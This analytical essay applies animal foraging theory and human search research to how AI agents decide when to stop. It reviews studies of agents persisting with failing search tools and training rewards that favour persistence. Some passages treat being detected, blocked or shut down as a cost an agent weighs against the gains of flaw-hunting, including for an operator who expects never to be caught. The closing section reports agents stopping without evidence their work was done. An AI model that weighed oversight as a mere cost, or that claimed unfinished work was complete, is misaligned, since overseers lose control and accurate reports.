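The forager should add another type only if that type's value per hour of handling, e/h, is greater than R. Otherwise it would do better to keep searching. It can therefore rank all types by e/h and add them from the highest down until the next one would lower its average.

Suppose an agent looking for software flaws finds a major lead about once every ten hours of searching, and each one takes an hour to follow up and is worth $1,000. The agent earns about $1,000 every 11 hours, or $91 an hour. If a minor lead also takes an hour but is worth $60, the agent should ignore it, however common minor leads are, because it could earn an average of $91 in that hour by pursuing only major leads. But if major leads turn up only once every 20 hours of searching, the average drops to about $48 an hour and the minor leads become worth following.

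Low value alone is no reason to ignore a lead. In the original example, a $20 lead is worth following if it takes six minutes, because that is $200 an hour.

If searching and handling both become a hundred times as fast, e/h and R both rise a hundredfold, and the agent should ignore the same leads as before. If only handling becomes faster, the minor leads soon become worth following. With enough copies running at $1 an hour, any lead worth more than $1 per hour of handling is worth following, including all the $60 ones. An operator with spare computing would therefore differ most from a busy person in how it treats the low-value leads that the person ignores.

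The ranking can change when a human reviewer's time is scarcer than the agent's. If every lead takes half an hour to check, major leads are worth $2,000 per hour of the reviewer's time, minor ones $120 and quick ones $40. The reviewer should then ignore the quick leads if there are enough major and minor ones to fill the day, even though quick leads ranked above minor ones when the agent's time was scarce.

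Animals generally prefer prey with a higher value per hour. According to Stephens, even a critic's tally found support for this in over 75% of the relevant studies. The model also predicts that a forager will always take a given type of prey or always ignore it, and this prediction has consistently failed. Stephens noted that a little randomness in an animal's choices is enough to remove the prediction, so its failure is weak evidence against the rest of the model.

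### Energy, danger and missed opportunity

A forager can have reasons to leave a patch that have nothing to do with the next one. Brown (1988), in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, argued that an animal should stop when

harvest rate = energy cost + predation cost + missed opportunity.

An experimenter can find this point by measuring the food the animal leaves behind, which Brown called the *giving-up density*. He mixed three grams of millet seed into trays of sifted soil in Arizona, let wild rodents forage overnight or through the day, and weighed what remained. Footprints showed which of four species had visited. Giving-up densities differed consistently between species, and between trays under bushes and trays in the open.

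For an AI agent, energy cost corresponds to computing, and missed opportunity to the other avenues it could be working on. Predation corresponds to the risk that someone detects the agent and blocks it, suspends its account or shuts it down. (How far the risk of detection deters attackers is a separate question.)

When computing is cheap, the other two terms largely determine when to leave. Suppose that in the example where a copy's gains start at $100 an hour, each hour also carries a 1% risk of an incident that would cost $2,000. The expected loss is $20 an hour, so the copy should stop when its gains fall to $21 an hour, after taking 79% of the patch. Making computing ten times cheaper raises that share only to about 80%. At that lower price, a copy that ignored the risk would take 99.9%.

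Brown's rule also agrees with the earlier result about hourly prices. If an agent costs c per hour wherever it is, a cut in c lowers the energy cost but raises the net amount the agent could earn elsewhere by the same amount. The sum doesn't change, so the best time to leave stays the same.

The analogy fails in several ways, one of which is that an agent has no hunger, and hunger affects how much danger an animal will accept. In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, a researcher gave some gerbils dishes of extra seeds and released barn owls into their aviary. The gerbils left more food in their foraging trays when owls were present or when they had extra food. Those with extra food also responded more strongly to owls on the following night. A well-fed gerbil gains less from another seed, so danger matters more in its decision to keep foraging. An agent that gets credit only for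 finishing its task has no equivalent of a full stomach, because finishing is worth as much after a hundred failures as it was at the start.

The agent also may not bear the costs. A gerbil that ignores owls may die, but when an agent runs up a bill or loses an account, its operator bears the loss and the same model can start again the next day. Costs affect the agent's choices only if its training or instructions make it account for them. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested used up a doubled budget for no gain, contrary to Brown's rule.

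Software flaws don't grow back, either. Charnov's theorem assumes that the average rate of gain stays the same, which requires a supply of fresh patches to search. In a single program, every flaw that someone finds and fixes leaves fewer for the next search. New code brings new flaws, but old code doesn't gain any from being left alone. As the search goes on, the alternatives get worse, so the agent should accept lower and lower yields.

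*Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) shows that a forager that will eventually empty its whole environment does so fastest by moving between patches as few times as possible, which reverses the usual advice to leave a patch before it is empty. A defender who intends to find every flaw in a program should therefore finish each component before starting the next, because the total amount of testing is the same either way and extra switching only adds time. A defender with a week to find as many flaws as possible is closer to Charnov's forager and should leave each component while some remain.

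An agent can also return to an avenue it has left. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* describes how returning breaks another assumption when there are only two patches. The forager's only alternative is then a patch it has already partly emptied, so what it takes from one patch affects the value of leaving the other.

Brown's method might still be useful for studying agents. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a real program, but an experimenter could plant a known number and count how many an agent leaves. The experimenter could also separate the three costs. In *Effect of an Invasive Plant and Moonlight on Rodent Foraging Behavior*, researchers used the same seeds and sand at every feeding station, so that differences in the amount left would mainly reflect danger. An equivalent test for agents would keep the token price and the other avenues the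 same and change only the risk of detection. If the agent left the same number of flaws each time, that risk would not be affecting when it gives up.

### Rules a forager can actually follow

Charnov's theorem describes the best moment to leave, but a forager still needs some way to recognise it. An animal can't observe its exact rate of gain when food comes one seed at a time, and neither can an agent that finds a flaw every few hours. Stephens lists four simple rules for when to leave: after a fixed number of finds, after a fixed time, after a run of bad luck, or when the estimated rate of gain falls to some level.

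The best rule for leaving a patch depends on how the food is spread among patches. If every patch holds the same number of items, the forager should count its finds, because it can work out how many are left. If some patches are rich and many are nearly empty, it should leave after a long stretch without a find, because a recent find is a sign of a rich patch. If items are scattered at random, so that the number per patch follows a Poisson distribution, leaving after a fixed time works well, because what the forager has found so far gives no information about what remains, as with the proofreader's misprints.

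A token budget is a fixed-time rule, so it suits a search where flaws are scattered at random across components of about the same size, but not one where most avenues yield little or nothing and a few yield a lot.

Real animals may combine rules. Stephens describes an experiment in which blue jays could feed from a rich patch that ran out abruptly after three, six or nine items, or from a poorer one that never ran out. Each bird was tested with all three numbers, but the number stayed the same for long periods, often up to two months, so a bird could have decided when to leave by counting alone. The jays seemed to use both the number of items they had found and a run of failures to find more. The experimenters argued that this was safer, since a bird that only counted would miss the extra food if the patch ever became richer.

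*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar combination for a language model that searches for information. If the usefulness of its results stays below a threshold for a set number of searches in a row, a controller inserts an instruction to stop searching. During training, the controller can also prompt one more search if the model is about to stop while recent results are still useful and its confidence in the right answer is too low. The usefulness threshold is fixed, whereas under Charnov's theorem it would rise when the agent had something better to do and fall when it didn't.

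## Why people give up, and how far they do so rationally

People rarely count their failures or work out a rate of gain before giving up. They usually stop because they are tired or bored, or because something else has started to look more attractive. If these feelings track the value of continuing, dropping a tedious search is roughly optimal under the models. Otherwise, people will abandon some searches worth continuing and carry on with others that aren't.

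### Effort as a sign of opportunity cost

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) proposes that hard thinking becomes unpleasant because it keeps the mind from doing other things. Demanding work uses mental machinery that can handle only a few tasks at a time, so using it for one task means not using it for others. The brain compares the task with the next-best use of that machinery, and the person feels the result as effort. As the alternatives improve, the task feels harder, the person puts less into it, and performance falls. Another explanation is that hard thinking uses up a physical resource, but in this model performance can fall without anything running out.

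A forager deciding whether to leave a patch makes much the same comparison. For a person at a desk, the next-best use may only be daydreaming, which is always available and instantly rewarding in this model, according to *Feeling the force*. A difficult memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it should feel more effortful. The model treats exhaustion from lack of sleep as something different.

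On this account, a guard who stops watching the screens and daydreams may be acting rationally, because the guard enjoys the daydream while most of the benefit of spotting an intruder goes to the employer. Giving up can therefore be rational for the searcher even when it is the wrong decision for whoever wants the search done.

Opportunity cost is probably not the only reason people tire. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* adds the energy a task takes, limits on how much the brain can process at once, and effort-related processing units in the brain that gradually weaken with use. If that weakening is real, a tired person has become worse at the task, and rest should help even if the alternatives stay the same. If raising the pay late in a long session fully restored performance, that would favour Kurzban and Myers.

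It is also unclear which feeling leads people to stop. In the experiment in *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants' ratings of effort during a memory task tended to fall over time while their ratings of discomfort rose, and only discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again. People don't always avoid effort, either. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially when it might pay more. That fits a weighing of costs and benefits better than a simple dislike of effort.

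A more basic problem is that opportunity cost can explain, after the fact, almost any decision to stop, because people could always daydream instead. The theory makes predictions that could readily prove wrong only when an experimenter controls the alternatives. Even then, a successful prediction would show that people respond to opportunity cost, not that they estimate it correctly.

### Stopping too soon

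The best-known evidence that people stop too soon comes from searches for rare objects. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's team proposed that each run of empty pictures led people to give up a little sooner on the next picture.

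Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report the same effect in airport security screeners.

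Looking less carefully for rare things can be sensible. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe pointed out that it would be silly to spend much time looking for lions in a city park. The learning model illustrates this with numbers, if we assume that every miss in the 2005 experiment came from stopping too early. When half the pictures held a target, people missed 7% of targets, which means they gave up once the chance that a picture still hid one had fallen to about 6.5%. When only 1% of pictures held a target, the chance was below 6.5% before they started. Someone who always stopped at that threshold wouldn't have looked at all, yet the volunteers continued until the chance was about 0.3%.

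Whether a 30% miss rate is irrational therefore depends on how much a find is worth. Cancer screening typically finds cancer in 0.5% to 1% of exams. Suppose the rate is 0.5% and an extra minute per scan would cut misses from 30% to 12%. A radiologist would then find one more cancer about every 18 hours of extra work, which most patients would surely consider worthwhile.

But extra time may not be enough, because some misses aren't caused by looking too briefly. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a tool, those who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of the tools and those who could missed 10%. Many people had apparently seen the tool but pressed the wrong key in haste. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explained misses by radiologists, who typically spend 30 to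 90 seconds on a scan. The later hospital result suggests that rarity also matters at that slower pace.

People can stop paying attention before they stop searching. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T's rarity on misses. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, but they took slightly longer to decide correctly that there was no T, so they were still looking without paying attention. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect, and their measure of mind wandering relies on people's own reports.

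Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they want stronger evidence before reporting a target. A software tester who has seen hundreds of harmless oddities may likewise dismiss a real bug.

Becker and colleagues list many remedies that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Adding extra searches with known targets, and telling people afterwards where the target had been, did help. In a test with 102 students, it raised the share of rare targets they found. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that the students looked more readily at items resembling the known targets, but didn't inspect more items. Simply telling people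 to persist is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

People can miss rare items far more often than common ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may come from differences between the items themselves. In a simulation of video surveillance at Carnegie Mellon University, people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours and 25% when 25 did.

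People also tend to stop early in the *secretary problem*, where a searcher sees a known number of options one at a time in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The searcher succeeds only by choosing the best option of all. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then accept the next option that beats all of them. In 1997 Seale and Rapoport found that people tend to stop sooner than this.

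Hsiao and Kemp (2020), in *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem*, had 178 students play ten rounds with 20 price offers in each. Some students earned NZ$4.60 for each round in which they picked the highest offer. These students stopped after 9.4 offers on average if the offers were for a house and 10.1 if they were just numbers, compared with 13.6 for the best strategy. They picked the highest offer in an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with four for the best strategy. Students who earned a flat fee or a share of the price generally stopped even sooner, but they lost little money by doing so, because the stopping point hardly affected the average price in Hsiao and Kemp's simulation.

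Even the students who needed the highest offer may have been behaving sensibly. If 20 offers come in random order, someone who rejects the first seven has a 38% chance of getting the best one. Someone who rejects only the first three has a 31% chance but looks at about five and a half fewer offers on average. Rejecting three or four is the right choice if looking at each offer costs about 2% of the prize, which in this experiment was about ten cents' worth of time and boredom. Seale and Rapoport had similarly found that their computer simulation matched people's behaviour better when they assumed a search cost of 1%. An agent that can look at an offer for a tenth of a cent should reject the first seven.

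People also get better with practice. Several earlier studies had found no sign of this, but in a randomised experiment by Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, thousands of players improved greatly over a few games and soon came close to the best possible performance. People may improve in the same way at searches they repeat often and get clear results from, but someone looking for a new kind of software flaw may learn less, because they may never find out what they missed.

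### Staying too long

In other settings people stay too long. Constantino and Daw (2015) developed a game in which players harvest apples from a tree that yields fewer each time, and can leave at any point for a new tree. In a later version, described in *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, reaching a new tree took 6 or 12 seconds, and each harvest yielded 88% or 94% as many apples as the one before. Players received money for their apples and spent six and a half minutes in each of the four resulting environments.

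If each harvest takes three seconds, the marginal value theorem implies that a player should harvest five times before leaving when trees run down quickly and are close together, and ten times when they run down slowly and are far apart. In the two mixed cases, the player should harvest seven times.

People's choices broadly follow this pattern. Zalabak et al. (2026) cite several studies in which people and animals left when their returns fell below a threshold, consistent with the theorem. But their threshold tends to be too low. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that in most studies of people, other primates and rodents, foragers stayed longer than the theorem predicts.

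Staying too long often loses less than leaving too early. In the first of those environments, a player who harvests seven times instead of five earns 2.6% less, while one who leaves after three earns 5.6% less. So a player who is unsure of the right moment should lean towards staying. If the player suspects that some trees are richer than others, staying also helps to test whether this is one of them. Part of what looks like excessive persistence could therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty.

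People can also misjudge what else is available. In *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* (Garrett and Daw, 2020), people chose which options to accept and which to pass up as the environment got better or worse. They changed their choices more when it improved than when it deteriorated. Someone who is slow to notice that the alternatives have got worse will keep passing up modest options that have become worth taking. This bias leads people to give up too soon, whereas in the apple game they stay too long.

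People may also persist because of *sunk costs*, the money, time or effort they have already spent and can't get back. These can't be recovered whatever the person does next, so they shouldn't affect that choice. In 1985 Arkes and Blumer reported an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets received a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got the discount, although all the tickets gave the same access.

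Past spending can also make people give up. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated a well-known question about someone on the way to a play who has lost either $10 or a $10 ticket. Either way, the person is $10 worse off and faces the same choice. Yet 90% of participants would buy a ticket after losing the money, and only 77% after losing a ticket. People seem to add the lost ticket to the cost of the play, which makes a second ticket feel too expensive. The effect is clear but modest, since most people would still buy one.

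There is less evidence about why sunk costs matter. A dislike of waste may be part of the reason, but according to *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Arkes's 1996 studies of it had only 48, 55 and 55 participants, and one reported no statistical tests. People may also be less influenced by time they have spent than by money, a hypothesis of Soman's described in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. If so, a tester may drop a failing approach more readily after spending a week on it than after buying an expensive tool for it.

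### Cost, fatigue and fear

People sometimes give up too late and sometimes too early, and the type of search seems to matter. They tend to stay too long where they are still getting something, as with the apple trees, and to miss things where almost every attempt finds nothing. Searching for a serious flaw in well-tested software is more like the second case, so an agent's persistence could be most useful there. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody in these experiments was searching code.

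Suppose that ten of a program's 1,000 components contain a flaw, and that rarity affects a person reading the code as it affected the volunteers in 2005. The person would miss three of the ten, while an equally skilled searcher unaffected by rarity would miss fewer than one on average. An agent that kept paying attention where a person's attention would lapse could correct this human error, whether it was working for the program's owner or for an attacker.

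Some defences depend on attackers not bothering. A company may leave an old, obscure part of its system unexamined because searching it is dull. If attackers stay away because the search would cost more than it is worth, this protection will weaken as attempts get cheaper. But if they stay away because they get bored or underestimate their chances, a tireless agent could remove the protection even at today's prices.

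People stop because of high costs, fatigue, and fear of embarrassment or punishment, all of which an agent may lack. In the earlier worked example, a searcher whose attempts cost $10 each gave up after 37. Suppose that this searcher is a person, and that the $10 combines $2 of time and computing, $3 of tedium and $5 of expected punishment.

| Change | Cost per attempt | Attempts before giving up |
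|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 37 |
| Time and computing cost ten cents | $8.10 | 48 |
| No tedium | $7.00 | 56 |
| No fear of punishment | $5.00 | 73 |
| Cheap and no tedium, but still fear | $5.10 | 72 |
| Cheap, no tedium and no fear | $0.10 | 268 |

Cheap computing alone adds only 11 attempts, because tedium and fear still cost $8. The row with cheap attempts, no tedium and some remaining fear may describe an agent whose operator expects to be held responsible for what it does. The last row describes an agent whose operator expects never to be caught, or hasn't thought about being caught.

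An experimenter could separate these three reasons to stop by changing one at a time, as with the costs of foraging. Offering a more interesting alternative would test the opportunity cost account of fatigue, and telling people that they were being watched, or that they would remain anonymous, would test fear. The same tests on agents would show whether they lack these reasons to stop, since a model that learned from human writing might imitate human habits of giving up.

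Fear differs from cost and fatigue because it can rule out an avenue before the first attempt, however promising it looks. For example, most people would be embarrassed to ask a gym's receptionist to take a stranger off a waitlist. Some social fear is excessive, as when someone wastes a day to avoid asking a colleague a simple question. But fear of punishment or disapproval often makes people consider harm to others that they would otherwise ignore. An agent that keeps going where a person would get bored may be correcting a mistake, but a person who would stop for fear of hurting someone is probably right to do so.

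## How AI agents decide to stop, and how training shapes it

An AI agent may never stop out of boredom or embarrassment. Its search ends when it gives a final answer instead of taking another action, or when the harness cuts it off. A rational searcher would stop once repeated failures had made the expected yield of another attempt too low to justify the resources it would use. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using the failing search tool from the opening section.

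### A search tool that stops working

Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts the agent needs. The agent has eight actions, and can use each one to search the paragraphs, look up a word or give its final answer. When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph from a different question, so the agent receives fluent text on the wrong subject. If the agent gives up on the tool, it answers from memory.

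The tool could work throughout, fail throughout, fail one, two or three times and then recover, or work twice and then fail permanently. Suppose an agent knew that these six patterns were equally likely and that a working tool always returned something useful. If the first result was useless, the tool would have a 75% chance of recovering. After two useless results the chance would be 67%, after three 50%, and after four zero. The agent should therefore keep searching after the third failure and leave after the fourth. The real agents didn't know the patterns, but with this mix an agent would do badly if it always left at once or always stayed to the end.

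Four of the seven agents used the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The other three agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, the larger Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, which its developers had trained to search.

After each tool result, the experimenters copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the run. The agents judged 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless, but after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions.

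The three smallest models were right more often when they had to answer at that point (15–17% of the time) than when their runs continued (at most 7%). Their expectation that searching would work doesn't fully explain why they continued. At 595 points in its runs, Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances as better if it answered immediately, but it answered at only 32 of them.

Researchers can't easily tell what makes an agent stop, because a longer run of failures also means a later step. An agent that always answers at step five can seem to be responding to failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of the same length. In one, the agent had judged every result useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their *contrast* is the chance that the agent answers after the first history minus the chance that it answers after the second.

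The contrast is positive if a longer run of failures makes the agent more likely to stop, and zero if the agent's decision to stop depends only on how long it has been working. It is negative if the agent tends to answer after finding something useful, which can be sensible. But the separate analysis in the opening section accounted for earlier useful results and still found that further failures made the small models no more likely to stop.

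An agent wastes effort if its chance of giving up is the same after every failure. Suppose that each attempt at a workable approach has a 2% chance of success. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure makes an average of 100 attempts at an approach that can't work, and succeeds with 67% of workable ones. An agent that always gives up after 100 failures spends the same effort on the impossible approach but succeeds with 87% of the workable ones.

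### What moved the stopping point

Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompt or the harness to see what would make agents stop. The table's last column gives the range of contrasts across the four open models.

| Change | What the agents did when the tool kept failing | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rarely answered after five useless results | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed, one answered earlier | −0.32 to +0.01 |
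| Budget stated, with a countdown | Small models mostly answered on the last action | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Price per search stated, as well as the budget | Small models still waited for the last action | −0.19 to +0.09 |
| Stopping rule stated in words | Two models partly followed it, two answered early regardless | −0.31 to +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results shown | Small models did not stop on the count | −0.24 to −0.14 (three models) |
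| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | Had to answer after five useless results in a row | +0.33 to +0.37 |

Agents might have kept searching because they treated answering from memory as off limits. But permission to answer from memory led Qwen3-8B to answer too early, without making it more responsive. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

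The original prompt didn't mention a budget or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so further searching could have seemed harmless. When told both facts, the small models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. Waiting is reasonable if extra searches carry no penalty and the agent still answers in time. This also explains why doubling the budget only moved their answers to the new last action and roughly doubled the number of searches.

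The search penalty is therefore a better test of whether agents stop rationally. After five useless results, an agent could make two more searches before its last chance to answer. The stated penalty was 0.05 points per search, and a correct answer earned one point. The two searches would lose the agent 0.10 points, so they would have to raise its chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points to break even. A small model's answer from memory was worth about 0.16 points on average, but the small models still waited for the deadline. Only Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

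Once the prompt stated a price, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, and it got more right than under the enforced rule. But the prompt also stated the budget and gave permission to answer from memory. The experimenters didn't test Haiku with those two changes alone, so the price itself may have had no effect.

Enforcing the rule through the harness worked better than stating it in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had a contrast of +0.37 when the harness enforced the rule and +0.09 when the prompt stated it, and Qwen3-32B had contrasts of +0.33 and +0.08. Showing Qwen2.5-7B the running count raised its average success across the six patterns from 19% to 36%, but only because the model stopped early whatever the count was.

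A positive contrast is expected under the enforced rule, since the harness stopped the agents. It matters more that average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. Part of this gain came from making agents answer. When the experimenters replaced the agents' judgments with random ones, keeping the rate of "useless" the same, the small models kept some of the improvement. Using the real judgments accounted for 2.1 of Qwen3-8B's 2.6-point gain, but only 1.1 of Qwen2.5-7B's 4.5.

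The threshold of five also suited this particular tool, which never recovered after more than three failures. In an extra test where it recovered after five, the enforced rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14, because they had to answer just before the tool started working. (Whether enforced limits also make agents safer is a separate question.)

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decisions to stop depended partly on the evidence without help. Its contrast was +0.12 on a version of the measure based on when the tool actually failed. Of the 65 questions where the enforced rule made Sonnet 5 answer, it had run out of actions on 29 when unaided, compared with 282 of 284 for Haiku. The enforced rule still raised Sonnet 5's success with a failing tool from 40% to 51%. The experimenters tested Sonnet 5 on only 100 questions, but the result suggests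 that stronger models may be better at using the evidence to decide when to stop.

The main findings held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task. Irrelevant paragraphs are unusually easy to recognise, but real tools can also return text that is partly right or out of date. When the failed results were on topic, the agents judged them useless 76–97% of the time, and the unaided agents answered after five such judgments on 2–23% of questions. Most tests used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents now in use.

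### Judging a result and judging a task

Agents also carry on too long when their tools work. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports on six agents that searched a collection of about 100,000 documents to answer 830 hard questions. People had marked the relevant documents. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the searches found no new relevant documents. Runs that ended in a wrong answer or no answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones.

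The length of the failed runs doesn't by itself show that the agents were too persistent, because any searcher that stops on finding the answer will search longer when it doesn't find it. Liu, Mao and colleagues describe much of the extra searching as rational, since the agent still lacked an answer, but its queries had little chance of finding one. Better evidence is that after agents first found a document containing the answer, 58–74% of their searches added nothing new.

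A limit of 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that an agent stopped early would have given the same answer. A limit of 40 would have kept at least 97%. The second 20 searches might well be worthwhile if they cost only a few cents. But more searching did not mean higher accuracy. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents, typically made 14 searches and got 74% of the questions right, while gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, typically made 33 and got 38% right.

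Agents persist partly because they expect to succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models solving puzzles, searching for facts, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then went back to each step and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The models mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth of the run.

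Zhang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were almost always right about useless results. The two findings are consistent if judging one result is easier than judging a whole task. In the learning model, a searcher has to notice each failure and lower q(n), its estimate of the chance that the avenue is workable. The agents seem to be good at noticing failures but bad at lowering q(n). A model may also fail to act on its own estimates when they favour stopping, as Llama-3.1-8B's 32 answers out of 595 show.

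Although the estimates were poor, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run when the model first called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes called a task impossible shortly before completing it.

Some persistence is reasonable because failure is hard to predict. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small outside monitor to recognise coding runs that would fail. In one test, the monitor let 99% of the successful runs finish but stopped only 5% of the failing ones. An agent's internal activity may provide better evidence. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict failure early in a run.

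### Why free time rewards persistence

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If the reward counts only success, the model has no reason to stop early (see the section on optimal stopping). *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this idea.

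In their model, a problem needs K successful steps. At each moment the agent can try to advance, do something that makes no progress, or stop. Each try succeeds with the same probability p, which is above zero, whatever happened before. If T is the total number of actions, training maximises

P(at least K successes) − λE[T],

where E[T] is the expected length of a run and λ is the charge for each action. When λ is zero, time is free. The theorem holds that no policy with a finite expected length is then optimal.

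The proof starts with any policy whose expected length is finite. Such a policy makes some finite number of tries, M, before it stops. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᴹ, which is never zero, so the policy sometimes fails. A modified policy keeps trying whenever the original would have stopped short of K successes. Since every new try has the same chance of success, the modified policy is certain to reach K eventually. It therefore scores higher than the original, so the original can't have been optimal.

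This argument works only if the agent can't see whether its tries have succeeded. If it can, it may have stopped *because* it succeeded, so (1 − p)ᴹ is no longer the chance that all M tries failed. An agent that tries until it has K successes is certain to succeed and needs K/p tries on average. If K is 1 and p is 0.02, that average is 50 tries, which is finite and can't be improved on. The changed policy in the proof also requires a count of the agent's successes so far.

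If extra time carries no penalty, then, an agent that can see its successes should never give up before it succeeds, but it can stop afterwards. The original conclusion that any stopping point is too early still holds for an agent that can't check its own work, because one more try could always help. An agent writing a report may be in this position, while an agent running a program against a reliable test usually isn't.

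The proof also depends on every try having a chance of success. On an impossible task, p is zero and every policy scores zero, so the reward doesn't favour giving up over trying forever. If training mixes possible and impossible tasks that look alike, persistence sometimes raises the reward on the possible ones and never lowers it on the others, so the best policy is to persist on both.

Rewarding an honest report of failure wouldn't solve this on its own. Suppose success earns full credit and a report that the task can't be done earns half. If taking longer carries no penalty, the agent should keep trying, because it can still report failure later for half credit. If it has a deadline, it should wait until its last action to report. Zhang and colleagues' small models mostly answered on their last action once they knew their budget.

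Half credit for giving up shortens the search if attempts also cost something. In the worked example of optimal stopping, a searcher paying $1 per attempt for a chance at $10,000 gave up after 154 failures. If giving up paid $5,000, the searcher would stop after 119, because success would be worth only $5,000 more than stopping.

Zhai and colleagues suggest penalizing length, setting a token budget that depends on a problem's difficulty, or rewarding each verified step. A length penalty in training could teach an agent to stop, but that habit might not change with the price of computing. If tokens later became ten times cheaper, the agent would be no more persistent unless it could take the new price into account or someone retrained it. An agent's persistence may therefore depend more on the penalties its developers chose in training than on what its operator pays to run it.

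### How far the theory fits real models

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of their reasoning models needed. They took 1,880 correct solutions to mathematics problems from four models, cut each one off after every step in turn, and made the model answer from there. On average, 61–93% of the steps came after the model could give the right answer, depending on the model and the set of problems. On the hardest problems in one of the sets, the figure was still 46–85%.

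But even when a model gives the right answer after one step, there may be no reliable sign yet that the answer is right. When Zhai and colleagues stopped the model DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row mentioned the same final number, the amount of text fell by 68% and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often restated intermediate results before finishing the calculation. Much of the reasoning that looks unnecessary afterwards may therefore be hard to identify as unnecessary at the time.

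The measurements are consistent with the theorem but don't test it, because they include no comparison with similar models trained with a length penalty. The theorem also describes the best policy under a reward, and training may not find that policy. Search-R1 learned to search by reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues found that when its tool was failing, it answered after only one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it reached its action limit on 45%.

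Longer reasoning can coincide with less searching. When the tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. With reasoning on, it also answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions when the tool would have recovered after two failures, so the higher rate doesn't show good judgment about when to stop.

Some developers also train for persistence on purpose, as Tuquero reported, and a reward for success alone is one simple way to get it.

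### Stopping too soon

An agent can also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents started partway through unfinished tasks. Under one controller, agents in 40 of 66 runs stopped without evidence that the work was complete. This happened in no runs when the harness required such evidence before letting an agent stop.

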